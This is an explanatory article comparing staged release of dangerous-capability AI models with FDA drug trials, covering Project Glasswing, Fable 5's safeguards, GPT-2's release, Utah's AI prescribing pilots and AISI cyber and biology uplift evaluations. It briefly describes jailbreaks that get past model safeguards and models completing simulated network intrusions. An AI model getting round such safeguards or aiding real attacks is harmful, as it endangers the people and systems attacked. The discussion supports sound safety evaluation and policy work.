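# Releasing Dangerous AI Models in Stages: The Comparison with Drug Trials, Restricted Drugs and Expanded Access

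## How drugs are approved and how AI models are released

Staged release means giving a new artificial intelligence (AI) model to a small group of users first, then widening access in steps. Since April 2026, AI developers have used it for models that can help people break into computer systems or work on biological weapons. The developer first gives selected organisations access to such a model, and may later release it to the public with safeguards.

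Officials and scholars often compare the staged release of AI models with the way medicines reach patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Approval rests on trials that start with a few dozen people and end with hundreds or thousands. In both systems, nobody fully knows a product's dangers in advance, and limited use comes before wide use. The comparison is otherwise loose. Some people who speak of an "FDA for AI" want a government licence for each powerful model, while others want only a serious test before millions of people can use it.

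### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Drug development is slow and most candidates fail. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a case study, describes a process that starts with tens of thousands of potential drugs. The work before human trials takes three to six years, the trials take another six or seven, and the FDA's review takes six to twelve months.

Before anyone takes the drug, researchers test it for toxicity (the potential to cause serious harm) in laboratory and animal studies. They must follow federal rules called good laboratory practice, which cover staff, equipment, written protocols and the conduct of each study, according to the FDA's *Step 2*.

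The company, or "sponsor", then files an Investigational New Drug application with its animal data, manufacturing information, study plans and any earlier results in humans. The FDA has 30 days to review the application. It can let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial. The FDA's *Step 3* lists grounds for a hold, including unreasonable risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading materials for volunteers and too little information about the trial's risks. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments and the trial goes ahead.

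Trials in people normally run in three phases, each with its own question. In Phase 1 researchers want to know what the body does with the drug and how much of it people can tolerate, so they raise the dose and watch for side effects. The volunteers are usually healthy, though a new cancer drug goes to people with that cancer. In Phase 2 researchers give the drug to patients with the disease, look for signs that it works and learn its common short-term side effects. These trials are too small to settle whether patients benefit. That is the job of Phase 3, which also supplies most of the safety data and the basis for the label that physicians read. The FDA gives these typical figures:

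| Phase | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

*Phases of an investigation*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), gives a slightly different legal definition, with 20 to 80 people in Phase 1 and several hundred to several thousand in Phase 3. It also allows the phases to overlap. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that only about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases.

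Later trials enroll more people partly to detect rarer side effects. A side effect that affects one person in 1,000 has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once among 80 volunteers, and about a 95% chance among 3,000. Small early trials therefore protect people from common harms but provide almost no information about rare ones.

A sponsor whose drug gets through clinical trials files a New Drug Application, which contains all the animal and human data and describes how the company makes the drug. According to an FDA glossary in the California Courts' files, the agency has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and aims to act on at least 90% of standard applications within ten months. It sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The FDA considers a drug "safe" if its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks, so the sponsor does not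 have to prove that the drug is harmless.

The sponsor must also show that the drug works. The statute requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which for a long time usually meant two such trials. Since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on related diseases or similar drugs. Prasad and Makary (2026), who had both held senior posts at the agency, declared this the new default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. The FDA followed in June with draft guidance, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes. Under the draft, the single trial must be persuasive enough to provide most of the evidence that the drug works.

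How persuasive a trial result is depends partly on what scientists believed beforehand, as the draft recognises. The usual statistical threshold lets a useless drug pass 2.5% of the time. Suppose a trial also detects a working drug 90% of the time. If half of all drugs that reach such a trial work, about 3% of the positive results are false. If only one in ten works, 20% are false, even though the trials are equally good. A fixed threshold can therefore be too lax for a drug that was unlikely to work and needlessly strict for one already supported by strong evidence.

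Testing continues after approval. Companies run Phase 4 studies on several thousand more volunteers, and the FDA collects reports of harm from ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, stress that the FDA can still demand new warnings or take a drug off the market, so approval is reversible in practice.

The debate about AI often refers to two special arrangements for drugs. For a drug with serious risks, the FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which sets extra conditions on its use, such as certification for the doctors who prescribe it. Expanded access lets seriously ill patients who have no satisfactory alternative take an unapproved drug outside a trial. The rules for expanded access are in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the regulations on experimental drugs.

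### How developers release an AI model

A dangerous-capability model is an AI model that can give substantial help with severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The current debate began when the AI company Anthropic previewed one such model, Mythos, in April 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, those for which no fix yet exists, in every major operating system and web browser. Whoever finds a flaw first can either fix it or exploit it, which is why developers want to get such a model to defenders quickly and keep it from attackers.

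An AI company's own staff usually use a new model before outsiders do, and they increasingly use it to build the next one. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes growing fears that AI companies are close to a model that can train a more powerful successor without human help. If those fears are right, part of the danger arises before release. Unlike an untested drug in storage, which harms nobody, an unreleased model may already be writing its company's code.

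Outside testers come next. The main one in the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. As of May 2026, it had carried out 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. It had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had about 30 staff, by one think tank's count.

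The developer then gives the model to vetted customers, who use it for real work. Anthropic offered Mythos to trusted partners through Project Glasswing so that they could find and patch flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber through its Daybreak programme.

General access means that any customer can use the model through the developer's service. The developer usually trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors accounts for misuse and runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. These safeguards may make the public version less capable in some fields than the one vetted customers have, even where the underlying model is the same.

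Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, which are its numerical parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer being able to monitor its use, and can retrain it to stop it refusing requests.

No federal statute prescribes this order, and developers can skip or merge steps. The release of open weights is the most important step because, as long as a model runs only on computers that the developer controls, the developer can switch it off for one customer or for all. Anthropic did this with its Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026. According to the Cato Institute (2026), the White House had used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using the models, and Anthropic shut them down because it found the rule so complex to enforce.

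Once a model's weights are public, no one can shut it down, because any number of people may hold copies. In an interview with TechCrunch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Meta's LLaMA, an early model whose copies spread widely, "one of the genies that is out of the bottle". Theft of the weights at any earlier step would have the same effect. Even a complete shutdown of a hosted model only prevents further use, so a customer who has already used the model to write a working attack would still have it.

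### "Just like an FDA drug"

Marcus helped bring the drug comparison into politics. On 16 May 2023 he testified before a US Senate subcommittee beside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM (recorded in Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three concrete reforms. Marcus first proposed a safety review "like we use [at] the FDA prior to widespread deployment", as quoted in Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing*. He also proposed a nimble agency that would monitor systems after release and could recall them.

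In his remarks as printed in TIME's *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus wanted independent scientists to have access to AI systems before wide release, as part of a "clinical trial-like safety evaluation". Later versions of the idea often left this out. His proposal therefore combined a test by outsiders, a decision before deployment and a power of recall afterwards. The plan met immediate opposition. *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, called it "a terrible idea" that would slow innovation without really reducing the risks.

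Over the next year, think tanks, companies and legislators variously proposed licences for releasing a model, developing one or running a large data centre. Carpenter and Ezell, who doubted that a simple form of drug-style regulation would suit AI, complained that the debate relied on "vague metaphors". They defined approval regulation as a system in which a regulator must both require a firm to test its product and use the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was not approval regulation by this definition, because it required developers to report certain test results but no official could block a release because of them.

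The idea returned to the White House after Anthropic revealed Mythos. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which future models that create vulnerabilities would go through a process and be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law reported the remark the same day in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, the remark sets a higher standard than the FDA's, since the agency weighs known risks against benefits and does not require proof of safety.

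Hassett's colleagues backed away from the idea within hours. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, who had been the White House "AI czar" until March and still co-chaired the president's science council, argued that the real problem was Chinese models, which would soon have similar abilities. He said the country should harden its computer systems instead. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

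The draft order was much weaker than the slogan suggested. Developers could have chosen whether to give the government access to their most capable models for 90 days before launch. President Trump nevertheless called off the signing on 21 May, saying that the order "could have been a blocker". Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objected to the comparison on the further ground that the draft gave much of the testing to the National Security Agency, which works in secret. The FDA, by contrast, is a civilian body that publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court.

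On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the review period to 30 days. Sacks immediately insisted in a post that it was not an "FDA for AI", because it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime" (NewsBusters, *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, 2026). A few days later, he said in an interview that he opposed such a regime because the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month of delay mattered (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

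By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, Sacks was right about the order, which contains neither compulsory testing nor a veto. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued two days after the signing that the order ruled out an FDA for AI but laid the groundwork for a mandatory system. Within weeks, officials had used other powers to force Anthropic to withdraw a version of Mythos and to delay the launch of an OpenAI model. Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, still said on 3 July that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*.

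Sacks has since argued for relying on product liability, the law under which people can sue over harm from a defective product. In September 2026, he told AI companies to stop asking for an approval process that would replace it, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Approval and liability can coexist, as they do for drugs. A regulator can block a drug before it is sold, and patients can sue if it later injures them. The debate may soon move to Congress, where Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

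Any such bill would have to address what evidence should justify each step to wider access, as drug law does in writing. Before its main trial, a drug company can learn roughly what it will have to show, because the statute sets a standard and the FDA will discuss the trial's design in advance. A developer that wants to move a model from vetted customers to the public has no comparable federal standard to meet, and largely decides for itself which tests to run and what counts as passing.

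Another question is who should have stopping authority, the power to pause, narrow or end a release. The FDA can suspend a trial or refuse approval on grounds it has published. An AI developer can withdraw a model it hosts at any time, and the government has shown that it can force a withdrawal at short notice. Once the weights are published, neither can control the copies.

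## What makes a release stage a trial phase

A stage in the release of an AI model works like a phase of a drug trial if it meets four conditions. The developer states a question that the stage should answer. Only a limited number of people can use the model during the stage. Someone records the results, including the bad ones. And before the stage starts, the developer or a regulator sets a rule for which results would allow wider access and which would prevent it.

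The fourth condition matters most, because without it a developer can read almost any result as a reason to go ahead. The rule need not be a formula. After Phase 2, a drug's sponsor uses judgment to weigh the results against the cost of a bigger trial. In Phase 3, though, the sponsor names the main outcome and the statistical threshold beforehand, and a drug that misses the threshold usually fails. Reviewers can therefore check a release stage by asking which result would have kept the model from going further. If nobody could have named one at the start, the stage was not a trial phase, however carefully the developer chose its users.

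### Delays, previews and head starts

Several other arrangements can be mistaken for trial phases, the simplest being a delay. If a developer submits a model for the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 and no official tests it, the public gets the same model a month later and nobody has learned more about it.

In a customer preview, a company lets some customers try a product early so that it can fix bugs and see what people will pay for. The company may collect a lot of data, but it is trying to learn whether customers like the product, and it has often already set the launch date.

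A head start is harder to tell apart from a trial phase. In a head start, the developer gives a model to the people who maintain important software, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This can do a lot of good even if nobody learns anything new about the model. Its success depends on how many flaws the defenders fix in time, and its useful length depends on how soon other developers catch up. A trial phase should last until there is enough evidence to decide whether to widen access. A failed safety test can therefore be a reason to extend a trial phase, but extending a head start achieves little once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

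One stage can serve both purposes, but it then needs one measure of success for the repairs and another for the safety of wider access.

### The 3+3 rule

Before a Phase 1 trial, cancer researchers list the doses they will try and, to decide when to move on, define a "dose-limiting toxicity", a side effect bad enough to count against a dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* explains that they are looking for the dose at which a chosen share of patients, usually 20–33%, would have such a reaction.

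Most of these trials use the "3+3" rule. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* traces it to the proceedings of a pharmacology course held in Brussels in 1972. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. Three patients take the starting dose. They enter the trial one at a time, at least seven days apart.
2. If none of the three has a toxic reaction in the first cycle of treatment, the next three patients take the next higher dose.
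3. If one of the three has a reaction, three more patients take the same dose. If none of the new patients reacts, which makes one reaction in six, the researchers raise the dose.
4. If two or more patients react at the same dose, the researchers stop raising it and take the dose below as the highest tolerable one.

Anyone can work out how well this rule performs. Suppose that each patient has a probability *p* of a toxic reaction at some dose. The chance that none of the first three reacts is (1 − *p*)³. The chance that exactly one of them reacts and none of the next three does is 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × (1 − *p*)³. Adding the two gives the chance that the researchers will raise the dose:

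(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

If the true rate of toxic reactions is 10%, this comes to 0.729 + 0.177, or about 91%. If the true rate is 30%, it comes to 0.343 + 0.151, or about 49%.

| True rate of toxic reactions | Chance of raising the dose |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% |

These figures are consistent with those in *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, which reports a thyroid cancer trial that used the rule. The paper puts the chance of raising the dose at over 95% if a reaction affects 5% of patients and under 5% if it affects 70%.

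The rule is crude, because when 30% of patients would have a serious reaction, the dose still goes up about half the time. Applying the rule again at the next dose helps, since reactions are normally more common there. If the true rate is 30% at one dose and 50% at the next, the chance of getting past both is only about 8%. Statisticians have since developed designs that make better use of the data, but *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, which reviewed cancer trials from 2020 to 2022, found that 74% still used the 3+3 rule, down from 88% in an earlier review.

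AI developers should not copy these numbers. A patient with advanced cancer may reasonably accept a one-in-five risk of a severe reaction, but the public would not accept a model that helped one user in five to attack a hospital. Developers could instead copy the 3+3 rule's predictability, since its users can calculate, before the first patient takes the drug, how often it will let an unsafe dose through.

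### What it means when nothing goes wrong

Small releases often end without any known incident. How reassuring that is depends on how many people used the product. If each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of no harm in *n* independent uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest *p* consistent with seeing no harm is the value that makes this chance 5%. Unless *n* is very small, this value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

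So if 300 people take a drug and none has a seizure, the true rate of seizures could still be as high as 1%. In a prostate cancer trial, *Tolerability of concurrent external beam radiotherapy*, the researchers planned to treat as few as six patients at the highest dose. They calculated that if none of the six had a toxic reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 46%. (They used a slightly more cautious interval than the rule of three does, and with six patients the rule is only a rough guide anyway.)

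If 50 organisations use a dangerous-capability model for two months and none misuses it, the upper bound on the rate of misuse is 3/50, or 6%. Among two million customers, 6% would be 120,000. With 200 organisations, the bound falls to 1.5%, which would still be 30,000 customers. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million users without an incident, so the developer would have to release the model to the public first.

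Fifty organisations may send millions of requests, but requests from the same security team resemble each other, so the total is far from millions of independent tests. A developer who divided 3 by the number of requests instead of the number of organisations would therefore get a figure that is too small.

A worse problem is that the rule of three applies only if later users resemble the earlier ones. Drug trials have a mild form of this difficulty, since volunteers may be healthier than the patients who eventually take the drug. The difficulty is much more severe with AI misuse, because a developer picks its first users for being unlikely to attack anyone. If a bank's security team behaves well for two months, we learn almost nothing about what a ransomware gang would do with the same model, and adding more banks does not help. The 6% in the example is therefore a bound only on misuse by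 organisations like the first 50, and there is no bound for attackers because none were in the sample.

Attackers also learn from one another. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can post it online, and thousands of people can use it the next day. Because jailbreaks spread this way and drug side effects do not, even a sample that includes a few attackers could badly underestimate the danger.

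A pilot in Utah shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions under an agreement with a state office that relaxes some rules for AI experiments. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. That may well be right, but the monthly reports on typical users could not have revealed what the testers found.

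Vetted users can still show a developer whether the model is useful, what accidents happen in honest work and how often safeguards block legitimate requests. But to learn about malicious use, the developer has to get people to act as attackers.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In AI, the term "staged release" became known through GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and published the weights of a version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November.

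OpenAI wanted to know, roughly, whether bigger versions would make deception easier. It had results from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to publish, and added that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

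But exposure was never limited, because anyone could download each version. In a dose-escalation trial, a few patients take a low dose first. OpenAI in effect offered the low dose to everyone, which makes sense only if the low dose is harmless and any harm from a higher dose would appear in a weaker form beforehand.

There was also no rule for moving to the next stage. OpenAI had not said what credibility score, or how much misuse, would lead it to withhold the full model. By the autumn, probably no result could have done so, because two Brown University researchers had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August and further delay by OpenAI would have protected the public very little. The nine months were useful for research on misuse and detection, and they gave people some time to prepare. GPT-2's release had a question and recorded results, but it lacked the other two conditions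 for a trial.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic limited exposure much more strictly when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

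The programme gave defenders a head start, and observers understood it that way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the risks were credible and extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. Anthropic had reported a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Willison found what seemed to be the fix, dated 25 March, two weeks before the announcement.

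InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* reports that some online commenters recalled GPT-2 and suspected marketing, while others guessed that the model was too expensive to offer widely. A rule fixed in advance would have partly addressed these suspicions, because it would have committed Anthropic to releasing the model if certain results came in.

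The main figure from the first eight weeks was the number of flaws the partners found and rated high or critical in severity, which had passed 10,000 by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The count shows that the model was very useful to defenders. It cannot show whether the public should have the model, because a model that finds more flaws would be more useful to attackers as well. The count is also an incomplete measure of the defenders' head start. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, so the share repaired would have been a better measure than the number found.

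On the same day, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It chose them mainly for how much damage an attack on their software could do, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic did not name any result from the first 50 partners that would have stopped the expansion. This is reasonable enough if the programme is meant to give a head start on repairing critical software, because the case for adding a water company or a hospital supplier then depends more on its need than on the first group's results.

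From the beginning, Anthropic did state a condition for releasing the model to the public. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In April it planned to try new safeguards on a model from its less capable Opus line, where a failure would do less harm. That plan resembles dose escalation more closely than anything in Glasswing does. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that by late May Anthropic was planning to release Mythos-class models to all customers. But on 2 June the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built robust enough safeguards.

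One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations and attacks by its own testers and outsiders.

Perhaps the safeguards passed their final tests during that week. Or Anthropic may have lowered its demands in one respect. On 2 June it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but at the launch its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that they were "deliberately more conservative" and would block some legitimate work. Safeguards that block too much are easier to build than precise ones. Either explanation is compatible with a careful decision. But Anthropic's April and June announcements gave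 no pass mark, such as how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to withstand, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had met the original condition or Anthropic had relaxed it.

The model had also changed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page with a history of the series, describes Mythos 5 as an update of Mythos Preview with gains in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners on the same day it launched Fable 5 for everyone, so the partners had spent their nine weeks using an older and weaker model than the one underlying Fable 5. A drug company that changed its molecule between Phase 2 and general sale would have to explain why the earlier results still applied.

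Public access also began about four weeks before the 90-day deadline for Anthropic's report on Glasswing. The release did not rely on that report as evidence, which is another sign that Glasswing was never the trial on which the release depended. If the release had relied on the report, the timing would be a serious failing. The nearest thing to a trial for the public release was the testing of Fable 5's safeguards.

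To make Glasswing a trial phase as well as a head start, Anthropic could have published two rules in April for releasing the model more widely. For instance, it might have promised to wait until software makers had repaired 80% of the critical flaws reported to them and outside experts had attacked the safeguards for 1,000 hours without obtaining a working exploit. Those numbers are invented, and choosing good ones would be hard. Anthropic would also have needed to say what it would do if rivals had comparable models before the repairs were finished, since it expected that other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months.

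### Utah's acne prescriptions

The release closest to a trial phase is a pilot of a much less dangerous product. Nolla Health, which has an AI app for skin problems, began the pilot in Utah in the autumn of 2026. Its system can prescribe creams and other topical acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician checks a sample every week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

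The state's own account is stricter in one place and looser in others. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. Later reviews are weekly in the second stage and monthly in the third, and the monthly reviews must cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

The pilot's progress depends on results as well as patient numbers. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss a single "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription if, for example, the patient is pregnant or under 18. Companies can propose such benchmarks, but the state has to approve them. The office writes that missing one "stops the advance." A later severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every case. So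 the pilot tests whether the AI prescribes as physicians would, limits exposure, requires regular reports and defines a result that would prevent the next step.

Because the rule is public, anyone can analyze it as statisticians analyze the 3+3 rule. Suppose the office judged the AI on 100 independent cases. A system whose true rate of agreement with physicians was 90% would pass about 6% of the time, while one with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier use, would pass about 79% of the time. The rule would therefore distinguish the two systems fairly well, and more cases would improve it. The office speaks of "hundreds of cases", which the first 100 patients could supply only if many of them came back for more prescriptions.

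The rule on hard stops is weaker than it sounds because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test it. If ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant or otherwise ineligible and the AI catches all ten, it might still miss up to 26% of such patients in the long run. The office could easily fix this by adding made-up cases that should trigger a stop. It also has outside auditors stress-test the guardrails.

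Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of safety. Physicians make mistakes, and one who sees the AI's suggestion first may simply accept it. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, which is a reason for outsiders to check the agreement figures. Agreement doesn't show whether the patient's skin improves. In the Doctronic pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit after three months because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

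Doctronic's pilot also shows that a rule can change after a trial begins. At first, the system could qualify for the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. The state later required 250 within each group of medications. This was an improvement, because the original rule would have let a rarely used drug advance after only a few cases, but a regulator could also loosen a rule partway through a trial. Nolla's contract, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires all parties to sign any amendment to the company's plan, and the state publishes its agreements, so outsiders at least have a chance to notice a change.

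Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, called the state's approach to the Doctronic pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook". In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that the AI had to show consistent safety before the next phase. This is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not settle whether the evidence from that phase will be good enough for the second, when refills can go out before a physician has seen them.

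Utah has two advantages that the developer of a dangerous-capability model lacks. The first 100 acne patients are much like the next 500, so their results are a fair guide to what will follow. And a bad prescription for acne cream usually does limited harm, which a doctor can often put right. The state office is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo. By that standard, developers should not test whether a model helps people build biological weapons by giving it to 100 members of the public and watching for attacks. They need to find out before release, using tests that serve as proxies for the harm.

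## Testing what a model can do before access is widened

Developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities using methods that roughly correspond to those in drug development. The cheapest is an automated test, in which a model works through a set of problems and a program marks the results. This resembles laboratory work on cells, because researchers can repeat it under identical conditions but learn little about what would happen in people. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the most dangerous help they can from a model. Similarly, toxicologists give animals far more of a drug than any patient would take, to see what fails first.

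An uplift trial is a human trial that measures uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task, or a stand-in for it, with the model than without it. Researchers give the model to some participants at random, withhold it from the rest and compare how the two groups do.

All of these methods show danger more easily than safety. If a model breaks into a test network even once, the testers know it can. If it fails, the task may have been beyond it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time.

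### Simulated attacks on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Mythos Preview could attack computer systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* starts with "capture-the-flag" problems, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level problems, which no model could complete before April 2025.

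Such problems test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

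Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. This imprecision hardly matters for judging danger, because at a success rate of 30%, an attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

AISI's test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. On a real network, somebody might notice the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

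Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model to be bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested a month later, in May, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Cooling Tower successes justified AISI's caution and showed that the earlier failure was not a good reason to stop worrying about industrial plants.

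AISI's results were thus a good reason to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but if the model had done poorly on the same tests, that would have been a much weaker reason to release it.

### A trial with 153 novices

Biology is harder to test automatically, because a model can give accurate answers about laboratory work without being able to make a beginner good at it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether a model could make beginners better at this work. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

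The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone and without instructions on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at three of these: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. After the laboratory work ended, the team lowered the amount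 of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. Nobody analysing the data yet knew who was in which group, so the change could not have been intended to favour one of them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

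The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

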